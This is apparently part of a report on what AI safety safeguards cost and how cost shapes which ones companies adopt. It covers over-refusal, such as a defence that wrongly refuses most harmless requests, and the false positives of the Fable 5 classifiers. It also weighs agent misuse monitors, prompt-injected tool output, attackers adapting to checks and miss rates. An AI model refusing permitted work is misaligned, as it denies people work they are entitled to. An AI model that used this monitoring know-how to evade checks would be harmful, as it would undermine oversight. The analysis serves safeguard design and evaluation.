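When harmful requests are rare, the running costs depend almost entirely on harmless traffic. *StepShield* describes a cascade in which simple pattern matching decides most of an agent's steps and a language model judges the rest. When the share of runs in which the agent went against its instructions increased from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the language model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

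The cost of building and updating is the one term that doesn't grow with traffic. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, point out that a company has to retrain its probe with new labelled examples for each new model and each new kind of harm. In their test of telling true statements from false ones, a probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to the best result that model allowed, while a probe on a 72-billion-parameter model needed 240. By their formula, getting nine tenths of the way takes nine times as many, or about 74,000 and 2,200 labels. If each label took a minute of a $40-an-hour worker's time, the labels would cost about $49,000 for the small model and $1,400 for the large one.

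The terms mustn't overlap. A harmless request that the system refuses belongs under false positives or under lost capability, but not both. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a similar formula for whole AI systems. It adds up inference, retries, human review and the damage from failures, then subtracts the total from the value of the work that the system completes correctly. A failure can lower the result twice without being double counted, because the work the user doesn't get and the damage from the wrong answer are separate losses.

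Some published cost models seem to underestimate a cost because nobody multiplied how often it occurs by how large it is. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, estimates that a query with its automated checks costs 2.0 to 2.2 times as much as an unprotected one. The design also sends 1% to 3% of queries to a person. The paper describes this as a modest addition to the average cost per query, even though each review costs "orders of magnitude more" than automated processing. If a review costs 100 times as much as automated processing, reviewing 1% of queries doubles the total cost and reviewing 3% quadruples it.

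Comparing only computing costs can leave out a much larger cost from wrongly refused requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares two defences, ECSO, which makes up to four model calls per request, and SAGE, which adds only one. In one set-up with Gemini models, SAGE was cheaper per request but refused 76% to 100% of harmless requests. ECSO cost $0.00086 per request on one of those models, so switching to SAGE would save less than a tenth of a cent per request. If each wrong refusal loses the company $1, it would lose an average of at least 76 cents per harmless request with SAGE.

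### X and Y with prices

Suppose that running the model without any check costs $10,000 a day, each false positive loses the company $1, and a reviewer costs $40 an hour and needs five minutes per case. These prices are invented. Suppose also that both checks run alongside the model without delaying it or making its answers worse, and that they cost the same to build, so those terms don't affect the choice.

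| Daily cost | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $2,400 | $100 |
| False positives | $3,800 | $500 |
| Review | $12,700 | $1,690 |
| Total, before harm from misses | $18,900 | $2,300 |

Each day, X costs about $16,600 more than Y and stops one more harmful exchange, so it is worth choosing over Y only if preventing that exchange is worth more than the extra cost. Y stops eight harmful exchanges for $2,300, or about $290 each, so it is better than having no check if preventing one is worth more than that.

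Dividing cost by harm stopped would give the wrong answer here. X costs about $2,100 per harmful exchange stopped and Y about $290, so Y has the better ratio whatever the harm is worth. But if preventing each harmful exchange were worth $100,000, the company should spend another $16,600 to stop the ninth. Abbas and colleagues avoid ratios for a similar reason. In their example, one system completes 20% of requests at a cost of one cent per request, another completes 90% at ten cents, and each completed request is worth $1. The first delivers $20 of value per dollar spent and the second $9, but after costs the first gains 19 cents per request and the second 80 cents.

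Review makes up two thirds of X's total cost, so the result depends heavily on how long each case takes to review, and even more on the base rate. The next table shows how much preventing one harmful exchange must be worth for X to be the better choice.

| Harmful exchanges per million | No review | 1 minute per case | 5 minutes per case | 20 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5,600 | $7,800 | $16,600 | $49,600 |
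| 1,000 | $56 | $79 | $169 | $509 |
| 10,000 | $5.60 | $8.40 | $20 | $62 |

If preventing a harmful exchange is worth $1,000, Y is better in every column of the first row, and X is better in all the other rows. A company that knows its base rate only to within a factor of ten can't know the break-even amount any more precisely, even if it measures review times carefully. The figures in the "no review" column may also be too low, because without reviewers nobody lifts mistaken blocks, so each one probably does more damage.

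The $1 price for a false positive covers only the company's losses. Abbas and colleagues argue that the sum should include losses to users and third parties, since otherwise a system can look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate. If each false positive also wasted $4 of the user's time, the gap between X and Y would grow from $16,600 to $29,800.

Fixed costs matter most to small services. Suppose Y includes a probe that costs $100,000 to rebuild for each new model, and a new model arrives every 100 days, while X reads only text and needs no rebuilding. Y then costs an extra $1,000 a day. At a million exchanges a day, Y still saves $15,600 a day. At about 60,000 exchanges a day, the extra cost cancels Y's saving, and below that volume X is both cheaper and better at catching harm.

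### Comparing without a price for harm

A company that doesn't want to put a dollar value on a harmful exchange can choose a level of safety and find the cheapest way to reach it. Suppose it wants to catch nine in ten harmful exchanges. X already does, and the company can lower Y's threshold until Y does too. At the same prices, Y would remain cheaper than X as long as it wrongly flagged fewer than about 4,330 exchanges a day, which is almost nine times as many as before.

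*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies this approach to factual errors. The method picks a threshold that caps the share of bad answers the monitor misses. When the cap was tight, the monitor raised many false alarms. The researchers knew of no existing monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a maximum miss rate, so a buyer can't expect a supplier's data sheet to include such a guarantee.

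The company can also fix its budget and compare how much safety each check provides. With $5,000 a day, it could afford about 1,120 false positives from Y but only about 590 from X, because X's computing takes $2,400 of the budget. It would set each check's threshold to use up the budget, then choose the check that caught more.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors for AI agents under a limit on false positives instead of spending. It measures the share of harmful runs each monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation caught 95.6% of runs in which the user had a harmful goal, but when the harmful instruction came from a tool's output, no threshold brought its false positive rate below 63%. A version that judged the agent's current action caught 94.3%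 of the first kind of run and 99.7% of the second.

A 10% false-alarm budget is far too high for a busy chatbot. On the invented service, it would allow 100,000 false alarms a day, which would take more than 8,000 hours to review. A monitor that does well at that setting may be useless at a stricter one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a probe ranked an unsafe agent run above a safe one about 92% of the time, but it caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Other monitors in the same test raised false alarms on 18.7% to 20% of cases at thresholds meant to allow 10%.

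The paper also gives the smallest number of independent harmless examples that can establish, with 95% confidence, that a threshold keeps false alarms below a chosen rate:

examples needed = log(0.05) / log(1 − rate).

This is 59 examples for a rate of 5% and about 6,000 for Y's rate of 0.05%. Even 6,000 is enough only if the examples resemble live traffic.

A third method is to plot each option's cost against the harm it lets through, and discard any option that another beats on both. Economists call the remaining options the Pareto frontier. Kramár and colleagues drew this chart for Google's probes and Gemini classifiers. On their central estimates, Gemini 2.5 Flash used alone is discarded because their cascade beat it on both measures. The chart still involves some judgement about harm, since its error rate counts some mistakes as worse than others.

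Of the four systems in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ paper, this method leaves only the two-stage cascade and the final system on the chart, because the cascade beat the other two on every measure. The method would keep both X and Y, so it can't be used to choose between them.

An option's position on the chart also depends on which prices are used. *AgentDoG2* (2026) plots safety classifiers for agents against dollars per 1,000 judgements. If nobody sells a classifier as a service, the paper uses a public price for the model it was built on. Several classifiers with 4 billion parameters are therefore priced at $0.08 per million input tokens, one with 8 billion at $0.04, and a 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG at $0.03. The larger model is cheaper than most of the smaller ones because the prices come from different suppliers, so some cost differences on the chart may have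 little to do with the classifiers.

### Net benefit

Doctors face a similar choice when a test finds some cancers but also leads to biopsies for healthy people. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed a way to weigh the cancers found against the needless biopsies without using money. It starts from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a patient would want treatment or a further procedure. Someone who would have a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not at a lower risk, is willing to accept nine needless biopsies to find one cancer, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

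With n people tested and a threshold probability p,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p).

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use an example in which 10 of every 100 men have an aggressive cancer. A test finds four of the ten and wrongly flags nine of the other 90. At a threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09 × 1/9 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is 0.035 for the test and 0.053 for giving everyone a biopsy, so a man who is that worried about cancer would do better to have the biopsy without the test. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so readers can look up the net benefit at their own threshold.

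For X and Y, the calculation gives the following net benefits, in harmful exchanges stopped per million.

| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | −29 | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 times | 8.6 | 7.95 |

A negative figure means that the check is worse than having no check. X overtakes Y at 3,300 times, the same figure as in the earlier comparison of wrong blocks. At the invented prices, a false alarm costs $4.33, including review, so 3,300 of them cost $14,300. The other $2,300 of the $16,600 is X's extra computing, which the basic formula leaves out. Vickers and colleagues describe a correction called "test harm", which deducts the burden of the test itself. For an AI check, this could cover computing and delay.

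A company that does have prices can work out the threshold from them. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the rule as

threshold = loss / (loss + gain),

where the loss comes from treating a healthy person and the gain from treating a sick one. If a false alarm costs $4.33 and stopping a harmful exchange is worth $50,000, the company should block any exchange with more than about a 1 in 11,500 chance of being harmful. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that a threshold based on relative costs is the best one if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% really are harmful. Checking calibration at 1 in 11,500 would take hundreds of thousands of labelled exchanges, so in practice a company would probably have to adjust the threshold by trial.

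Flores and colleagues also used a language model to survey how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated classifiers, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so judged by accuracy alone, the invented service should have no check. Having no check gives the right result for 99.999% of exchanges, compared with 99.95% for Y and 99.62% for X. When it is uncertain how much worse one error is than the other, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging over a plausible range of values. A company might not know whether a miss is 5,000 or 50,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but X is better than Y at both ends of that range.

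### A threshold chosen by expected cost

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, works through such a calculation for an imagined company that uses GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, to draft replies to customers. Some drafts confuse two people's names. A monitor reads the model's internal activity and sends suspicious drafts to a senior member of staff. Munigety assumes that 2% of drafts contain an error, that an error costs $50 if it reaches the customer, and that a false alarm costs $0.42, or about 30 seconds of staff time. The expected cost per draft is

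error rate × share missed × $50 + (1 − error rate) × false positive rate × $0.42.

Munigety calculated this for a range of thresholds and chose the cheapest. At that threshold, the monitor caught about 99% of errors, and the cost was $8.96 per 1,000 drafts, compared with $1,000 without a monitor.

The company could also add a hand-written rule that checks the names in each sentence. At error rates from 0.5% to 10%, the first monitor alone was best. At 20%, the best choice was to use both and flag any draft that failed either check. With a 2% error rate, the errors the monitor misses cost only about $9 per 1,000 drafts. A second check can't save more than that, and its false alarms easily cost more. With a 20% error rate, the same monitor's misses cost about $90 per 1,000 drafts, and there are fewer correct drafts to flag by mistake.

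The formula includes the cost of reading correct drafts that the monitor flags but omits the cost of reading faulty ones, although staff have to read both. The monitor correctly flags about 20 faulty drafts in every 1,000, and reading them adds about $8, which nearly doubles the total. This is small compared with $1,000, but it changes Munigety's claim that the monitor pays for itself if an error costs more than $0.05. Reading one faulty draft costs $0.42, so the break-even price has to be higher than that. Munigety chose the prices and error rates for illustration, and the monitor told the names apart almost perfectly, whereas detecting deception would be much harder for a company.

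### Objections to pricing safety

Nobody has an agreed price for a pandemic or the loss of a power grid, but a company can often use the formula by knowing only whether the price of harm is above or below a threshold. X is worth choosing if preventing one more harmful exchange is worth more than $16,600. If a disaster would do $10 billion of damage, X meets that condition whenever a missed exchange has more than about a 1 in 600,000 chance of causing one. People who disagree about the exact risk may still agree that it is above that level.

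For harms that have no defensible price, Abbas and colleagues set a maximum probability, "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade", and compare costs only among systems that stay below it. This limit stops a company from offsetting deaths against savings on chips. The company still needs to use judgement, because if it insists on catching nine in ten harmful exchanges and buys X to do so, it has in effect decided that catching the ninth is worth at least $16,600.

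The company also has an incentive to set loose limits and give low estimates of harm. Abbas and colleagues would therefore involve regulators, independent overseers or the communities at risk, depending on the field, and have the figures published with the reasons for them. They would also apply each limit to every affected group separately, since a system can meet a limit on average while failing one group much more often.

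Another objection is that recall changes as attackers adapt to a safeguard. Pramod and colleagues accept that benchmark results probably overstate real safety, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't much reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. A company can allow for this by repeating the calculation with a range of recall rates. If attackers adapted to X until it caught only eight in ten harmful exchanges, X would stop no more of them than Y does and would cost about $16,600 more a day. If they instead adapted to Y until it caught only five in ten, X would stop four more harmful exchanges a day than Y, at an extra cost of about $4,150 each. The company would then need to know which check is easier to adapt to, and it can find out only by repeatedly paying testers to attack both. The cost of that testing belongs under building and updating.

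A weak safeguard may also look cheap because nobody notices its failures. It raises few alarms and gives reviewers little to do, and the company may never learn of the harm it misses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* includes an extreme example in which one test had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold, fewer than the 59 needed, so the procedure left the alarm switched off. The monitor then had a false positive rate of zero, which the paper rightly doesn't count as a success.

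Planted cases, like those used to test reviewers, would reveal some of these misses, but the company needs many of them. A check that catches all 30 planted cases could still miss about 10% of such cases in the long run, and distinguishing a 90% catch rate from an 80% one takes roughly 200 cases per check. If the company can't run that many, it has little evidence that X catches more than Y.

Finally, a formula that counts only costs omits what the company gains from a safeguard. The safeguard might win customers who wouldn't use an unprotected model, or allow an earlier release, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5's biology classifier. The company can subtract such gains from the total. Suppose X's higher catch rate let the company release a model 30 days sooner, and the model earned $50,000 a day and stayed on sale for 300 days. The gain would be worth $5,000 a day over that period, lowering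 the break-even amount from $16,600 to $11,600. This gain counts only if the company would otherwise have waited, and the total should also include the harm that X fails to catch in those 30 extra days.

### What an evaluation should report

Abbas and colleagues propose a minimum set of measures for whole AI systems, including how often people have to review the output and how results change after an update. For a single safeguard, a useful evaluation would give:

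- the share of harmful cases caught, how many cases the researchers tested, and whether they fixed the threshold beforehand;
- the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, what counts as one case, and which users the false positives affect most;
- the added model calls, tokens and memory, with typical and slowest delays on named hardware;
- the share of cases sent to people, the minutes each one takes, and how often reviewers recognise real harm;
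- capability scores with the safeguard on, and how refusals and fallbacks affect them;
- the labels, computing power and staff time needed to build the safeguard, and how often the company must repeat the work;
- any prices used, who bears each cost, and how far the prices and base rate can change before a different option becomes best.

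## How cost affects which safeguards AI companies adopt

AI companies rarely publish the calculations behind their choice of safeguards, so outsiders have to judge the effect of cost from the reasons companies give and from what they release. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic give an unusually plain reason, writing that the computing overhead and refusal rate of the first Constitutional Classifiers "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Anthropic was already using classifiers of this kind, so the statement does not show that cost kept a working safeguard out of its products.

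### Before and after the cheaper classifiers

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Constitutional Classifiers running on Claude Opus 4 from its release in May 2025, about seven months before the company tested the cheaper version on live traffic. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had greatly reduced false positives since the research stage, expected "only moderate compute overhead", and could exempt vetted organisations from some blocks. Cost therefore didn't stop Anthropic from using the classifiers, though it may have limited how widely it used them. Another possible explanation for the narrow coverage is that biological weapons worried Anthropic most.

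The same uncertainty applies to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released alongside Opus 4 under a less strict safety standard. Anthropic said it treated the two differently because Opus 4 had improved substantially on tests related to weapons, while Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly. Cost could also explain the difference, because a separate classifier adds proportionally more to the cost of a smaller main model.

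Classifiers covered more subjects once the cheaper design existed. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. Three separate classifiers at the original overhead of 23.7% each would add about 71% to the computing bill, while three at 1% each would add about 3%. The lower cost probably made wider coverage easier to accept. But the models had also become more dangerous in these subjects, which is the reason Anthropic gives for the wider coverage.

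A company that has adopted a safeguard doesn't necessarily run it on all its traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in coverage that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap may have had nothing to do with cost, but anyone who assumed full coverage would have overestimated both the cost of the filters and the protection they provided.

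### Layered checks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI runs some of its checks with Safety Reasoner, which works from a written policy, so staff can change what it blocks faster than they could retrain a classifier. OpenAI says this flexibility is sometimes worth the extra computing power and delay, but that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. For a familiar risk with plenty of examples, the ordinary classifier may therefore be both cheaper to run and more accurate. Safety Reasoner makes more sense for a new risk, where the examples don't exist yet and the policy may change every week.

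Google's published reasoning is mainly about the running cost of monitoring every interaction, which its probes and cascades greatly reduce.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use cascades, but their first checks initially differed. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first check looks for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's looked for attempts to get round the safeguards. Checking for a topic is simpler, but it sends biologists' ordinary questions to the next check too. By September 2026, Anthropic's cybersecurity probe was also sending on any traffic it classified as related to cybersecurity.

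Cost seems to have influenced how companies designed these safeguards more than whether they adopted them. In some launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of its computing power to safety reasoning, far more than Anthropic's newest classifiers need. OpenAI could have used much less by relying on simpler checks alone.

### Fable 5 from launch to retuning

Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards several times between June and September 2026, sometimes making them stricter and sometimes looser.

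| Date | Change | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with almost all biology blocked and a wide safety margin for cybersecurity | Many more blocks than in earlier launches |
| Soon after launch | Decision to make a hidden safeguard visible | More false positives |
| July 1 | Return after export controls, with a new cybersecurity classifier | More blocks in routine coding |
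| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with revised cybersecurity safeguards | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The biology classifier was still so broad that users would face false positives, but Anthropic preferred that to delaying the release by weeks or months. Safety evaluations usually omit both delays and false positives, but Anthropic weighed them against each other and explained its choice publicly.

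The dates allow a rough check of that estimate. The improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of those days, so launching with the broad classifier gave the public about 40 extra days with the model. This assumes that improving the classifier would have taken just as long without a release. If user complaints helped Anthropic improve it, the wait would have been longer.

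The hidden safeguard for AI development work involved a different trade-off. Making it visible after users protested meant accepting more false positives. A comparison based only on false positives would favour the hidden version, but it would leave out the loss of trust and the time people might spend trying to understand why a good model had given them a bad answer.

#### The export controls

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government responded to the Amazon researchers' findings by applying export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

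Anthropic's new classifier blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it probably prevents little harm, because less capable models can do the same work. The suspension may help explain why Anthropic added it. Closing a service for 19 days loses as many requests as wrongly blocking 1% of them for 1,900 days, or more than five years. Fable users whose requests were blocked also still got an answer from Opus 4.8, whereas a suspended model gives no answers. Anthropic doesn't say that the government made the classifier a condition of lifting the controls, only that the two worked closely on it. But if the classifier brought the model back even a few days sooner, it could have been worth its false positives to the company even if it prevented no harm.

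#### The August and September reductions

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train the biology classifier, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The new classifier blocked far fewer questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Professional researchers gained much less, because Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

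The September reduction in interventions came partly from allowing more requests. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 lets all users search for weaknesses in source code, which people write. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which computers run, because attackers often have only that version. Allowing a category of work reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, if source-code searches had caused 30 of every 100 interventions, allowing them would account for half of the 60% fall.

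Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports the 60% figure along with an 85% reduction for medical and biology questions. The 85% figure probably repeats the August improvement, since Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Counting it as a further reduction would suggest that only about 2% of the original biology fallbacks remained, instead of 15%.

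Anthropic published much less about how the changes affected protection. In August it said it had checked that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful requests and risky research, but it gave no miss rate. In September it reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers had reached the top of the scale on an internal test of harmful cybersecurity requests. Once classifiers reach the top of the scale, the test can't show small differences between them, and even a perfect score on 300 examples would be consistent with missing up to 1% of similar cases. The test also doesn't measure misses in live traffic. For the July classifier, Anthropic said that harmless requests would trigger it more often but didn't say by how much.

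A company may have good reason to keep detailed miss rates private, because attackers could use them to find the category with the weakest protection. An overall miss rate would reveal less. Customers notice that Fable blocks them less often, but without an overall miss rate, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much protection the company gave up, if any.

#### Customers and revenue

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) says that Anthropic was trying to reduce some safeguards after customers complained about refusals. Axios' other September article quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is only one person's account, and a routing company benefits when people use several models. Perla's customers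 can also switch models more easily than most, so they may not be typical, but they would be among the first to leave.

Complaints can't explain all of the loosening, because Anthropic had already told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve the safeguards over time. OpenAI takes a similar approach with Safety Reasoner. Customers may have affected how quickly Anthropic made changes it had already planned.

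A safeguard could cost a company more in lost business than in computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, growth that Mowshowitz considers slow by the company's standards. The post lists possible causes, including Fable's data retention rule, unpopular Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and the time of year.

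Those figures put the previous quarter's revenue at about $11.6 billion, so each percentage point of growth was worth about $116 million. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion. Even if all of that was spent on inference, classifiers that used 1% of it would have cost no more than $150 million. If the retention rule reduced growth by at least 1.3 percentage points, it cost Anthropic more in revenue than its newest kind of classifier would have cost in computing power. Nobody has published an estimate of the rule's effect on growth, so it could have been smaller than this or much larger.

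### Amodei's prisoner's dilemma

Amodei writes that Anthropic's classifiers reduce its profit margins and that nothing requires companies to keep their classifiers. He warns of a prisoner's dilemma in which "companies can defect and lower their costs by removing classifiers". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if neither does.

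As an invented example, suppose two companies each spend $3 million a year on classifiers. If either company removes its classifiers, the added risk of a disaster costs each company an average of $2 million a year, through stricter laws and lost public trust. The table shows the change in one company's yearly profit, compared with its profit when both companies keep their classifiers.

| | Rival keeps its classifiers | Rival removes its classifiers |
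|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its classifiers | No change | Loses $2 million |
| Company removes its classifiers | Gains $1 million | Loses $1 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $1 million better off without classifiers. If both companies follow this reasoning, each loses $1 million.

Cheaper classifiers can remove the dilemma. If they cost $600,000 instead of $3 million, a company that removed them would save $600,000 but lose $2 million, so it would do better to keep them whatever its rival did. This is about the same proportional drop in cost as from 5% of inference costs to 1%.

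Amodei also calls the situation a problem of negative externalities, meaning that other people bear much of the harm. This problem is harder to solve because the companies may have no financial reason to agree to keep a safeguard. Suppose each removal costs each company only $200,000 because most victims of an attack would be outside the industry. Both companies would then profit if both removed even the cheap classifiers, and the public would bear the loss. Amodei thinks voluntary standards and outside evaluations may help, but that governments may ultimately have to act, starting with transparency rules.

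In his argument, Amodei counts only the computing a company would save by removing its classifiers. The company would also stop annoying customers with false positives and might attract some of its rivals' customers. As the cost of computing falls, these benefits could become a stronger temptation than the savings. They are also easier to pursue gradually, because a company can narrow what a classifier blocks without removing it.

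#### Safety frameworks and competitors

Some companies' safety policies have let them change their own requirements in response to competitors with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision in 2025. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival's unprotected model already posed a serious danger, weaker safeguards at Anthropic would add little to it.

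These clauses make Amodei's worry more plausible, because one company's decision to drop a safeguard can give others grounds to weaken theirs. But the grounds must concern risk, so a company couldn't use the clauses to weaken a safeguard just to save money. Mowshowitz sees a related attitude in Anthropic's prospectus, which he reads as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow the development of more powerful models only as part of an industry-wide effort.

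Anthropic made its safeguard stricter when it redeployed Fable, even though the finding that other companies' models could do the same work might have justified a weaker one.

#### Differences between companies

Amodei says that some other AI companies use classifiers against biological weapons and some don't. That difference is weak evidence that cost was the reason. A company with a less capable model may not need the same protection, and one that publishes its model's weights can't make people run a classifier with it, even if the classifier costs almost nothing.

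It would be better evidence if a company removed a classifier from a dangerous model to lower its prices. Anthropic's changes to Fable are not an example of this, because Anthropic kept the classifiers running and changed what they block.

OpenAI's behaviour in September also doesn't fit a simple race to weaker safeguards. On the day Anthropic announced fewer interventions, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop users' tasks. It also planned to limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so the same commercial pressure led to different decisions. But OpenAI was about to release a new model widely, while Anthropic had nearly three months of complaints about Fable to respond to. The more useful comparison will be how much OpenAI loosens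 Astra's safeguards over a similar period, and what it then reports about missed misuse.

### Government pressure, law, reputation and staff

Governments can impose costs on a company for having a safeguard as well as for lacking one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails, and that the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk when it refused. A few months later, the same government imposed export controls after learning of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. A comparison of computing power and false positives would omit both costs.

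Laws have had a less dramatic effect. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that documents how it assesses and reduces severe risks. This documentation probably makes a classifier harder to remove quietly, though it doesn't make one cheaper. Not every safeguard results from formal rules. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two cybersecurity risk tiers under its own framework, but it added further protections to the public version because the model had performed so well on tests of attacking software.

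Safeguards can also improve a company's reputation. After Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down or strengthen safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that open discussion of danger has helped Anthropic stand out from competitors, and notes that the company's reputation for safety attracted Coxon to the job. The site adds that warnings in a prospectus carry legal liability, so Anthropic must now describe the risks more carefully.

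However, a company that cared only about its reputation might choose a conspicuous safeguard over an accurate one, because customers and journalists can easily see that a model refuses to discuss viruses but not how many harmful requests it misses. Investors may also discourage spending on safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to pay for safety to make it sound more like an ordinary business.

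Staff time can be harder to obtain than computing power. The people Anthropic moved to Fable's safeguards had to stop other work. The company later promised to create a team to watch for reports of successful attacks at all hours. It also promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers. Experienced safety engineers are difficult to hire in a month. A company that is short of them may use a broad classifier because it hasn't had time to build a precise one, and more of its users' harmless requests are then flagged. Anthropic's account of the biology classifier fits this explanation because the improvement took time, expert advice and retraining, and the company doesn't mention a shortage of chips.

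### Stronger safeguards, cheaper safeguards or restricted access

There is fairly good evidence that counting every cost would favour cheaper safeguards in many cases. Anthropic named overhead and refusals as obstacles, reduced both, and then used classifiers for more subjects. But once a check adds only 1% to computing costs, removing that cost entirely would save a company less than it would by halving the false positives of a classifier that blocks most biology questions. A company that counted both computing and false positives would probably work on accuracy next.

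The case for stronger safeguards depends mainly on the harm they prevent, but public evidence of this is poor because companies seldom publish miss rates from live traffic. The export controls give companies another reason to pay for stronger safeguards. Suppose a stronger safeguard cut the yearly chance of a 19-day suspension from 10% to 5%. It would save an average of about one day of service a year (0.05 × 19), or roughly 0.3% of annual revenue. That could pay for some extra computing, but it wouldn't justify driving away 1% of customers. To justify a safeguard that drives away many customers, a company would need to estimate the harm it prevents.

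Restricted access suits legitimate users who are easy to identify and whose requests would otherwise often be blocked. In a hypothetical case, a security worker spends five hours applying for access, and each false positive wastes five minutes. The worker would have to avoid 60 false positives to recover the time spent applying. That would take about three months for someone who gets one every working day, but 30 years for someone who gets two a year. The calculation leaves out the company's cost of checking applicants and the loss to people it wrongly rejects.

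The US government's actions in June suggest that it, too, cared about who was using the model, since it first allowed the version with fewer safeguards to return for organisations it was willing to trust. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that officials approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure before they lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic dates the Mythos 5 approval to June 26, four days before the controls on Fable 5 were lifted.

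A company can also restrict the task instead of the user. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for weaknesses and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. All Claude Enterprise customers can use it, although only vetted users can work with Mythos 5.1 directly. Defenders get some of the stronger model's abilities without applying for access, and Anthropic doesn't have to judge the purpose of every possible request. This works only for tasks the company has built a product for, so a security worker with an unusual problem would still need vetted access or the weaker model.
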